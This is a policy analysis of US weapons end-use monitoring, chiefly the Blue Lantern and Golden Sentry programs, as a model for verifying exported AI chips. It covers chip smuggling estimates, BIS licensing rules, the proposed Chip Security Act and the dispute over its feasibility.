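# Blue Lantern and Golden Sentry: US weapons end-use monitoring as a model for verifying exported AI chips

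## Why governments check weapons and chips after export

End-use monitoring means checking, before or after an export, that the approved recipient has the item, keeps it secure and uses it as agreed. The United States monitors weapons through two programs. The State Department's Blue Lantern covers sales by private companies, and the Defense Department's Golden Sentry covers transfers from one government to another. Both programs exist because officials approve an export based on the buyer's promises, and the goods then leave the country.

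AI chips now pose a similar problem. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Restricted chips have continued to reach China, many through companies in Southeast Asia that looked like lawful buyers.

### Two routes for arms exports

Foreign buyers can acquire American weapons in two ways. In a direct commercial sale, the buyer negotiates with the manufacturer, which needs an export license from the State Department. In a government-to-government transfer, the US government is the seller or donor. These transfers include Foreign Military Sales, in which two governments negotiate a purchase agreement, and the Defense Department's Building Partner Capacity programs, which equip and train foreign forces. State also oversees Foreign Military Sales as a matter of foreign policy, but the Defense Department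 monitors the weapons after transfer. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites State figures that put transfers of defense articles, services and activities at a record $117.9 billion in fiscal year 2024.

How a US weapon is sold determines which program monitors it after export. Golden Sentry covers Foreign Military Sales, and Blue Lantern covers direct commercial sales (Congressional Research Service, 2020). Two identical rifles in the same country can therefore fall under different programs, depending on who sold them.

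Blue Lantern, the older of the two programs, began in September 1990, according to an archived State Department page, International Information Programs' *U.S. System of Enforcement of Export Controls* (2001). It targeted what officials called the gray arms trade, in which buyers use fraudulent documents to get weapons through legitimate channels for users the government would have refused. When the page was written, the program ran about 400 checks a year, some at random and some in response to warning signs.

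Congress then made monitoring a legal duty for both routes through a law of July 21, 1996, which added section 40A to the Arms Export Control Act. The section, titled *End-use monitoring of defense articles and defense services* in the U.S. Code, requires the President to set up a monitoring program for everything sold, leased or exported under that act or the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961. The program must, "to the extent practicable", provide "reasonable assurance" that the recipient complies with US requirements on use, transfer and security, and that it uses the items for the purposes for which they were provided.

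This standard is modest because it doesn't require certainty or a count of every item. However, it requires closer verification of exports that involve sensitive technology, are especially vulnerable to diversion or misuse, or could have significant consequences if lost. Congress told the President to identify these high-risk exports using the standards that already applied in Blue Lantern, so the older commercial program shaped the law for both programs.

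The Defense Department was slower. Four years after the amendment, GAO's *Foreign Military Sales* (2000) was still urging it to tell field staff what to look at during routine observation and to send Congress the reports that section 40A requires. Golden Sentry began around this time. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which manages the program, described it as the agency's response to section 40A in *End Use Monitoring (EUM) Responsibilities in Support of the Department of Defense* (2002). That memorandum gives no founding date, but it refers to a "First Yearly Update" on Golden Sentry from April 2001, so the program existed by then. According to a news release from DSCA (2004), the agency began its push on recordkeeping and inventory control in early 2002.

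### Diversion and misuse

Governments check exported weapons and chips because they worry about diversion and misuse. Diversion is the movement of an exported item to a person, place or purpose that the exporting government did not approve. Misuse, in the narrower sense, occurs when the approved recipient still has the item but does something with it that the agreement forbids. The statute's phrase "diversion or other misuse" makes diversion a kind of misuse, but distinguishing them is useful because they require different evidence.

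The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes an attempted diversion from 2004, when someone applied for a license to export pistols to Central America. A pre-license check revealed that the supposed end user was a front company set up by a firearms retailer who was under investigation for breaking local gun laws. The State Department denied the license. The fraud concerned the buyer's identity, so a visit and some questions could expose it.

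Misuse is harder to catch by checking inventory. Under the Arms Export Control Act, recipients may use American weapons for purposes such as internal security and legitimate self-defense, unless their agreement sets other terms. An army that uses its artillery to attack a neighbor without provocation may still have every gun accounted for and secure. GAO separates three kinds of violation: using an item for an unauthorized purpose, transferring it to an unauthorized party, and failing to keep it secure. Poor security often makes unauthorized transfers possible.

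### Accelerators and the supply chain

An accelerator is a chip built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Most of those at issue here are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. Because an accelerator can't work on its own, a server maker such as Supermicro or Dell builds several into a server, a computer in a flat metal case. Technicians slide servers into racks, steel cabinets about as tall as a person or taller, and cable them together so that many chips can work on one problem. The racks sit in a data center, a building that supplies them with power and cooling. Exporters therefore usually ship servers rather than loose chips, and a visitor to the finished data center sees rows of closed boxes.

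Ownership can change at several of these steps. Nvidia may sell to a server maker, and the server maker to a cloud company. The cloud company may put its machines in a building that somebody else operates and rent out computing time on them. Nvidia knows its direct customer but does not necessarily know who buys or rents the chips after that.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia hardware on a huge scale, shows how a chipmaker can lose control of where its chips go after a sale. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) recounts reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, and that chips kept reaching it through other Nvidia customers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators that he could not answer for the companies his customers resold to.

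BIS was no better placed, because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper and its suppliers could ship to it without a license. BIS therefore probably had no application on file naming an end user to check the facts against. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says the bureau has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

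In late 2025 the US government asked Nvidia to check on the chips that Megaspeed had imported. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia's auditors found about 86,000. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia told officials it had visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had let it identify "substantially" all of the chips, though it has not said how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Even if none of the remaining 50,000 or so chips were smuggled, Nvidia, which designed them, could not account for them in its first check.

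### How many chips have gone astray

AI chip smuggling is no longer seriously disputed. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the diversion of AI chips to China and other unauthorized countries "indisputable". Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, who had earlier maintained that there was no evidence of diversion, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and corporate filings to trace likely pathways, including purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia.

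The hearings did not establish how many chips were smuggled. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, gives the most careful public estimate. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median amounts to roughly a third of all the AI computing capacity in China.

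Epoch combined two estimates to reach that figure. For the export-side estimate, it added up the diversion alleged in indictments and investigative journalism, discounted the total for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled it up for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. For the Chinese-side estimate, it multiplied the number of gray-market vendors by the volume each one handles, then allowed for chips that bypass those vendors, which gave about 700,000. Epoch gave more weight to the export-side estimate because its cases come with specific quantities.

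Epoch estimates total smuggling by scaling up the alleged cases, so the result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Its central guess is 25%, within a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud because nobody has measured the rate for chips. The estimate also relies heavily on two cases, which account for about 252,000 of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents alleged to have been smuggled. One is the prosecution of several Supermicro employees, whom the Justice Department accuses of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, and the other involves chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed. If Nvidia did later locate nearly all of the Megaspeed chips, the total falls to around 170,000. Epoch's model accounts for this possibility by allowing the Megaspeed contribution to be zero.

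Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent of one another. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on that figure to estimate a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch modeled its vendor calculation on CNAS's. Part of the CNAS evidence was a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for controlled chips and implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS (2025) called these data patchy and likely unreliable.

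Juniewicz compared customs records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Such gaps can have causes other than smuggling, such as two customs services classifying the same goods differently. If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled chips, at the roughly $34,000 per chip implied by Megaspeed's reported purchases, it would amount to just over 90,000 chips through Malaysia alone. The total across all routes is probably in the hundreds of thousands, but public evidence doesn't support a more precise estimate.

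### What makes chips like weapons, and unlike them

Whether weapons monitoring could work for chips depends on how closely chips resemble weapons. Five features matter most: the number of items, the value of each, who owns them, how they move, and whether anyone can use them remotely.

AI chips differ from the most closely monitored weapons in their number and in how much each one matters. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of one family of accelerators, the TPU, in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The Defense Department reserves enhanced monitoring, Golden Sentry's stricter tier, for sensitive types such as night vision devices, cruise missiles and shoulder-fired missiles. It is hard to see how to shorten a list of accelerators in the same way, because each chip in a shipment is as sensitive as the next. But one stolen accelerator gives its new owner very little, whereas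 a stolen Stinger can bring down an airliner. Chip losses become strategically important in the thousands, so a monitoring system for them could probably tolerate small errors that would be alarming in a missile depot.

Weapons sold government to government are easier to monitor than chips because the owner is a state. Under the terms set out in DSCA's *Golden Sentry End-Use Monitoring Program*, that state needs prior written consent to transfer an item to anyone other than its own officers, employees or agents, or those of the United States. A state that commits a substantial violation can lose access to future deliveries. Accelerators mostly belong to companies, some of them new and thinly financed, and such companies can dissolve. According to McGuire, Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, and it went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips. In this respect, chip exports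 look more like the commercial sales that Blue Lantern covers, which can also involve front companies.

Armies routinely move weapons, and in war they fire or lose them. An accelerator in a working data center, by contrast, can stay in the same rack for years, so an empty slot is at least a reason to ask questions. But servers are easy to crate and ship.

The biggest difference between weapons and chips is that a customer in another country can rent an accelerator over the internet, whereas a missile is useful only to someone who has it. Megaspeed installed servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal until a November rule from BIS (2026) restricted it. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity. Even an accurate inventory would miss the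 remote use entirely. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore has the same location whether it serves an American company's regional customers or an intermediary with ties to China.

No published proposal for AI chips appears to use Blue Lantern or Golden Sentry as its template. CSET researchers favor a similar approach, in which ping-based location verification produces leads and physical inspections follow them up. The ping method times a chip's replies to signals from known servers to estimate how far from them it can be. But the researchers' executive summary mentions neither arms program. The case for borrowing from weapons monitoring is therefore an inference from documented features of the two systems, and its strength depends on how closely they match.

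## What the buyer agrees to before delivery

US officials have no general right to enter a foreign army's depot or a foreign company's data center. They need permission, which is easiest to get while the buyer is still waiting for delivery. When one government sells weapons to another, the sales agreement includes that permission. Private arms sales rely on a more limited document. For AI chips, the buyer's obligations depend on which kind of approval the exporter used, and some chips have been exported without needing approval.

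### The Letter of Offer and Acceptance

A Foreign Military Sale is made through a Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA), in which the US government offers items on stated terms and the purchasing government accepts by signing. Price, quantity and delivery vary between LOAs, but every LOA includes the standard terms in DSCA's *Figure C5.F4. Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA) Standard Terms and Conditions*. The promises that make monitoring possible are among the purchaser's general undertakings in those terms.

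The purchaser may use the items only for listed purposes, which include internal security, legitimate self-defense, preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, joining regional or United Nations security measures, and helping less developed countries with public works. Any purpose in a defense agreement between the two governments also counts, and they can agree on others in writing. These categories are broad, and the terms don't define "legitimate self-defense", so a government accused of misusing a weapon can usually argue that its use was permitted.

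The buyer must get US consent before passing on hardware, training, plans or technical information. A related clause forbids modifying or copying the items without consent.

The buyer agrees to give each item "substantially the same degree" of security protection as the United States gives it. The buyer must also promptly report any possible leak of classified material.

Those promises would be hard to check without the end-use monitoring clause. It requires the buyer to allow scheduled inspections or physical inventories when the United States asks, and to show US staff its inventory records. The clause applies to every item sold under the LOA, sensitive or not. It does not provide for surprise visits, and the two governments may agree to verify by some other means. A separate clause preserves the US right to investigate reports of unauthorized use.

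The United States needs these clauses because ownership of the weapons normally passes to the buyer at the manufacturer's loading facility, before shipment. After that, American access to them depends on the buyer honoring the agreement. The terms require the two governments to resolve any disagreement through talks, without tribunals or other third parties.

A 2007 DSCA memorandum, *Standard Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA) Note for End-Use Monitoring (EUM)*, made an updated note on monitoring mandatory for all new LOAs, and for amendments to older LOAs that lacked an earlier version of the note. In 2010, DSCA's *Update of Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA) Standard Terms and Conditions* moved the note into the standard terms. The 2007 rule on amendments let DSCA add inspection rights to an old deal when the two governments changed it. Governments have repeated reasons to change these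 deals because armies need spare parts and upgrades for decades. A company that has bought a rack of servers may have less reason to reopen its contract.

Transfers under Building Partner Capacity programs don't include the standard terms, because the recipient isn't buying anything. The recipient instead accepts its duties in a separate agreement under section 505 of the Foreign Assistance Act, according to *LOA Standard Terms and Conditions* (2024), a textbook chapter from the Defense Security Cooperation University.

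For weapons under enhanced monitoring, DSCA adds notes to the individual LOA that set stricter requirements for storage and accounting. Buyers of Stinger missiles, for instance, must store the missiles in a different place from the reusable gripstocks that fire them.

### The end-user certificate

A direct commercial sale requires a State Department export license instead of a contract between governments. For significant military equipment and classified items, State also requires form DSP-83, the Nontransfer and Use Certificate, which is the American version of an end-user certificate. The foreign end user and any foreign company that takes delivery on its behalf must sign the form, and State can require the end user's government to sign too.

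By signing the certificate, foreign companies promise not to re-export, resell or otherwise dispose of the items outside the named country without the State Department's written approval. The certificate names the end user and the country and describes the items, so officials can check these details. If someone else turns out to have the items, the certificate is evidence that a signer lied or broke a promise.

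However, the form has no inspection clause like the one in an LOA. An embassy officer conducting a Blue Lantern check must ask to see the goods, and the owner can refuse. The officer's leverage is that State can deny the current license or the next one. Officials also can't simply trust a certificate, because the gray arms trade that Blue Lantern originally targeted relied on fraudulent documents.

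### Chip licenses and approved data centers

AI chip exports work more like commercial arms sales, with BIS in the State Department's place. BIS can attach conditions to a license, and the license holder, usually the exporter, must tell the other companies which conditions apply to them. A condition could require the buyer to accept visits. Outsiders rarely learn the conditions, whereas an LOA is generally open to public inspection, within the limits of national security. In March 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks reviewed the first license for Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China. They warned that it endangered national security, but disclosure restrictions kept them from giving details, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026).

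License conditions also don't apply to a chip that needs no license, which was the difficulty with Megaspeed in Singapore. BIS narrowed this gap in November 2026 with a rule that requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt, though the exporter must report those sales. A company like Megaspeed would now have to appear on a license application before its chips shipped.

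The closest thing to an LOA for chips is Data Center Validated End-User status, which BIS created in a rule that took effect on October 2, 2024. BIS approves a data center operator in advance, and exporters can then ship to it without a separate license for each sale. Operators can get this status in countries where chips would otherwise need a license, except those under a US arms embargo, such as China.

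According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers*, four departments (Commerce, Defense, Energy and State) decide together whether to approve a data center operator's application. They can ask for the operator's customer list, its physical and network security plans, and an account of any dealings with sanctioned parties. They also consider whether the operator agrees to on-site compliance checks. An approved operator gets a letter of conditions, which may include inspections by US officials and limits on how much computing power it supplies to countries of concern.

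BIS also requires the operator's host government to approach the Commerce and State departments and assure them that the technology will be "safe and secure". An ordinary chip license does not routinely require this.

Every six months, the operator must send BIS a report listing the items it has received and when it received them. The report also covers how the operator is using its computing power, who its customers are and what they use that power for. An army under an LOA has to produce its records only when US staff ask for them. The operator can move chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites.

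On paper, this status gives US officials more regular information than an LOA does. Its weak point is the host government's assurance of safe and secure use, which does not clearly include a commitment to admit American inspectors. The status is also voluntary, so an operator that dislikes the terms can have its suppliers apply for individual licenses instead.

It is less clear how much of the 2024 program is still in force. In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and split validated status into "universal" and "national" versions. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it repealed most of it. Morrison Foerster names two parts that BIS kept: a license exception for chip manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of US controls over chips that foreign factories make with American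 technology. Validated status for data centers came from an earlier, separate rule, so the repeal does not necessarily end it. Whether its original terms apply again depends on how the November rule treats the 2025 changes. If those terms do apply, the status could become more attractive, because Malaysia and Singapore are now among the places where chips need a license.

### Sales to China under the January 2026 rule

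BIS took another approach in the rule it released on January 13, 2026, which made H200 sales to China possible. The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. In return, exporters must make many certifications, which Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes.

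Some of the conditions protect American supply. The computing performance the exporter ships to China and Macau must be less than half of what it ships to customers in the United States, and the exporter must certify that the sales won't delay American orders. An independent US laboratory must also confirm the chip's specifications before export.

The exporter must also submit the Chinese customer's procedures for screening its own users, describe the customer's physical security, and identify remote users in eight jurisdictions, including Russia, Iran and China itself. If the customer sells AI as a service, the exporter must verify the customer's commitment not to transfer model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without disclosure.

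Nearly all of this is information the exporter supplies before shipment. Mayer Brown's summary of the requirements includes no right for anyone to visit after delivery, although BIS could add one to a particular license. Without such a right, BIS has only the exporter's description of how a Chinese data center protects its servers, whereas an LOA lets US staff inspect the site in person.

### The Chip Security Act

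Congress is considering a more general duty. Representative Bill Huizenga (R-MI) and Senator Tom Cotton (R-AR) introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga offered a version for the House's annual defense bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Its wording may differ in places from the committee's version.

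The bill would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data center chips that companies send abroad. Despite the name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. The original bill, on the website of the House Select Committee on China, defined it in one line as a security mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, or a physical one. A later draft from the House Rules Committee added examples, including periodic on-site audits. The June text lists these:

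- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the end user's approved destination
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of them or another company the government considers reliable
- ping-based location verification
- anything else that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern

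The first item closely resembles what Golden Sentry does with sensitive weapons. The bill does not specify who would carry out the audits or what would give the auditors the right to enter the building.

The Secretary of Commerce would choose among these mechanisms and could set different ones for different regions and companies. The Secretary would have 210 days from enactment to report to Congress on the options, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to issue a final rule. Annual reviews would begin by the end of the second year, and the Secretary could then require stronger mechanisms.

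The bill's reporting provisions are weaker than one might expect. The Secretary can choose whether the final rule requires companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it should be, or when there are signs of tampering. Without that requirement, BIS might never hear about a failed check. The Secretary may also keep a record of each chip's location and current end user, and may require anyone in the supply chain to provide the information for it. That record would resemble the Defense Department's serial-number inventories, but the bill doesn't require it.

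The test for chip diversion is narrower than the one for weapons. A purchaser under an LOA breaks its promise by giving a missile to anyone without US consent. The main requirement in the June text covers only illegal diversion to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or another country the Secretary names. A smuggler who moved servers from Malaysia to Thailand, on the way to China, might not trigger the mechanism until the last leg.

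Huizenga's text also includes several concessions to chipmakers. It does not direct the Secretary to require kill switches, or location verification that needs hardware changes. The Secretary could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and foreign rivals were selling enough uncontrolled chips, but would first have to send Congress a quantitative justification.

### The dispute over feasibility

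Chipmakers have opposed the bill from the start. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade groups told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the bill's tracking requirements were "burdensome". They asked for a full technical review before any legislation, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. By March 2026 the association was calling the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

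Another objection is that location verification could give attackers a way into the systems that the chips run, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Foreign customers may also distrust chips that report to American servers, and Chinese officials have already questioned Nvidia about the security of its products. Wary buyers could turn to Huawei, although Transformer judged Huawei's chips to be far behind.

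Supporters reply that most of the technology already exists. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100. It also complains of a catch-22, because the trade groups want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before anyone has to deploy it.

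The cost looks small compared with the value of the chips. According to Transformer, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, estimates that a firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that the ping method would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

In November 2026 Foster went further and told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia privately agreed with him that chip tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes the interview. Foster said that Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this" during technical discussions. They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

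This is one side's recollection, from a cosponsor of the bill, but it fits what Nvidia has said publicly. The CAIS Action Fund quotes the company as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Foster's account also covers only whether location verification is feasible, and making it hard to fool is more difficult.

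The argument over feasibility applies mainly to pings, because US officials have done on-site inventories of weapons for more than two decades. If the Secretary relied on audits, the harder problems would be staffing and access.

### Whether the bill becomes law

As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law. Its sponsors have tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defense bill, which Congress rarely fails to pass. The House approved its version of the defense bill on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news story republished by Senator Jim Banks' office, reported that month that Senate leaders would include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills in a package of changes to the Senate version.

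By late August the three bills were in the Senate version of the defense bill, but the White House and the technology industry opposed them, as Morgan Chalfant reported in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (2026). The White House's opposition is a little awkward because its own AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exploring location verification. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled support for the chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Committee members still wanted the bills in the final defense package, so their inclusion was not yet secure.

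The AI Overwatch Act, one of the companion bills, would give Congress 30 days' notice before BIS could license advanced chips for China and several other countries, much as Congress gets notice of major weapons sales. Mayer Brown reports that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, defended the idea at a January hearing by comparing chips to missiles. The bill borrows the approval stage of an arms sale but has no equivalent of Golden Sentry.

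### Governments, companies and exporters

An LOA binds a government, which controls both the weapon and the territory where the weapon is kept. By signing, the government agrees both to show the weapon and to let American officials work in the country. With chips, those decisions usually belong to different parties. A data center company can agree to inspections, but its government can still object to US officials carrying them out on its territory.

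A BIS license places duties on the exporter first, and on the foreign buyer through the license's conditions. The threat of losing future licenses does little to deter a buyer who doesn't plan to order again.

The Chip Security Act would work mainly through exporters and chip designers such as Nvidia, which are the easiest companies for Washington to hold to account but the furthest from the data center. If the Secretary chose on-site audits, Nvidia would presumably have to write a right of entry into its sales contracts, and every reseller would have to require the same of the next buyer. Nvidia's troubles with Megaspeed suggest how easily this arrangement could fail. Pings would depend less on contracts, though somebody would still have to keep the chip online and its software intact.

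Data Center Validated End-User status is closest to the weapons model because BIS seeks commitments from both the operator and its government. A US administration could build on this status if it wanted LOA-style terms for chips. The main change would be for the host government to explicitly permit inspectors to enter, rather than give only a general assurance.

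## Targeted checks on buyers: Blue Lantern and its Commerce Department counterpart

A State Department regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *End-use monitoring*, makes every export under a State license subject to Blue Lantern checks. The department can't visit every buyer that signs an end-user certificate, so officials check one or two licenses in a hundred. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs a similar program for the goods it controls, including AI chips, and now completes more than four times as many checks a year as Blue Lantern.

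### How a Blue Lantern case works

The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), which licenses commercial arms exports, also runs Blue Lantern. GAO's *Export Controls* (2023) describes the procedure.

When an American manufacturer applies for a license to sell rifle scopes to a foreign distributor, for example, DDTC screens the companies named in the application against its watch list, an internal database. The list includes parties the government already restricts or bars and others that officials want to examine more closely. DDTC updates the list after unfavorable checks, so a company that fails one can expect more scrutiny the next time it appears in an application.

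The watch list grew from about 241,000 entities in fiscal year 2024 to about 295,000 in fiscal year 2025, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of State's annual report on the program by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. DDTC made only 3,750 new entries in fiscal year 2025, so most of the growth must have come from somewhere else, perhaps adding another agency's list in bulk.

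Most name matches don't lead to a check. DDTC reviewed 173,514 matches in fiscal 2025 and began a little over 390 checks, or about one for every 440 matches. Many matches are probably companies with similar names. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures Impede Efforts to Monitor End-Use Check* (2020) describes a comparison of export records with the names on three BIS lists of restricted parties. The comparison produced more than 1,300 potential matches. BIS examined 40 and found that 39 involved a different address from the one on the list. The other was a possible violation that BIS already knew about.

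DDTC can also select a case without a match. Its analysts look for warning signs in the end user, the goods, the destination and the shipping arrangements, and licensing officers or other agencies can refer cases to them. According to the National Law Review's *Blue Lantern Report*, the checks focus on unfamiliar foreign parties, sensitive technology and unusual shipping patterns. State said in 2001 that it chose some cases at random, but GAO's list of selection factors does not include random selection.

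If DDTC decides to check the distributor, it sends a cable (an official message) to the US embassy in the distributor's country. The cable may include questions for the embassy to ask, such as whether the distributor really ordered the scopes. Embassy staff then write to the host government or to the company. DDTC recommends that they also visit, especially if the company is new to DDTC. Visitors can see how the company operates, stores weapons and keeps its inventory, which is hard to judge from a letter.

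The embassy cables its findings to DDTC, which closes the case as favorable if the facts check out, and as unfavorable if they conflict with the license application or nobody can confirm them. If the embassy couldn't finish the check for practical reasons that don't reflect badly on the buyer, DDTC can close the case as "no action".

This comparison depends on a complete application. State's inspector general reviewed 21 applications for its 2019 *Audit of Department of State Directorate of Defense Trade Controls Export Licensing* and found that licensing officers had approved 20 of them even though required information was missing. State has since carried out the audit's recommendations.

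### Before and after shipment

State's options depend on when it makes the check. In a pre-license check, before State approves the export, officials establish who the buyer is, whether the transaction matches the application and whether the end user ordered the goods. If they find problems, State can deny the license, return the application without action or add conditions to reduce the risk. It can also remove a doubtful party from the application and let the rest of the deal go ahead.

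In a post-shipment check, officials ask whether the parties named on the license received the goods and are using them as the license allows. State can suspend or revoke the license, but the buyer may already have the weapons. State occasionally makes a pre-shipment check, when new information raises doubts about an approved export that hasn't yet left.

State can also refer an unfavorable case to law enforcement or to its compliance office, which investigates possible violations. GAO found that from fiscal 2013 through 2021, State reported 4,361 checks and referred only 85 cases, about 2 percent, to the compliance office. Exporters voluntarily disclosed 8,547 possible violations over the same period, so State learns of many more from exporters than from Blue Lantern.

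The program affects licensing more than it leads to compliance referrals. In fiscal 2019, unfavorable cases led DDTC to recommend denying more than 130 license applications, removing a party from them or returning them without action, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export End-Use Checks Continue to Find Problems*. DDTC referred only eight cases to the compliance office that year.

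### Results from fiscal 2018 to 2025

In fiscal 2025, the State Department began checks on more than 390 license authorizations or requests in 82 countries. It closed more than 350 cases, including some begun earlier, and found 27 percent of them, or about 95, unfavorable.

The table covers fiscal 2018 to 2025, except 2023. Figures for years before 2025 come from the same law firm's summaries, including *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* for 2024, *Defense Export Checks Find Rate of Problems Holding Steady* for 2022, and *Defense Export Checks Find More Problems* for 2021 and 2020.

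| Fiscal year | Checks begun | Cases closed | Unfavorable | Refusals to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 466 | 585 | 29% | 68 |
| 2019 | 187 | 181 | 56% | 4 |
| 2020 | 272 | 181 | 24% | 5 |
| 2021 | 281 | 256 | 30% | 29 |
| 2022 | 305 | 226 | 30% | 25 |
| 2024 | 292 | 341 | 36% | 32 |
| 2025 | over 390 | over 350 | 27% | 55 |

The unfavorable rate was unusually high in 2019, at 56 percent (101 of 181 cases), although the firm's opening line for that year gives it as "more than 40 percent". State began fewer than half as many checks as in 2018, and a change in which cases officials chose or closed is a more likely explanation than a temporary doubling of dishonesty among arms buyers.

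The regional rates are even less stable. In fiscal 2025, half the cases closed in South and Central Asia were unfavorable, compared with 33 percent in North Africa and the Middle East, 23 percent in East Asia and the Pacific, 22 percent in Europe, 17 percent in the Western Hemisphere and 10 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. But South and Central Asia accounted for only 4 percent of the checks State began, about 16, so a few cases can change its rate sharply. The region's rate was 81 percent in 2018, 25 percent in 2019 and 17 percent in 2024.

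The most common cause of an unfavorable finding in fiscal 2025 was refusal to cooperate, which State cited in 55 cases. It cited derogatory information or an unreliable foreign party in 29 cases, and failure to confirm that the goods had been ordered or received in 20. In nine cases officials couldn't confirm that the foreign party existed, and in five the buyer lacked secure storage.

These causes add up to 118, more than the roughly 95 unfavorable cases. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg don't explain the difference, but a single case can evidently have several causes. In fiscal 2021, the listed causes also outnumbered the unfavorable cases, 106 to 77.

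Refusals have risen sharply since 2019, when there were four. A company that refuses may have something to hide, or it may have ignored a letter from an embassy it had never dealt with, since State's 2019 category included parties that failed to respond. State can withhold approval in either case before it issues a license, but a failure to respond is much harder to deal with once the goods have shipped.

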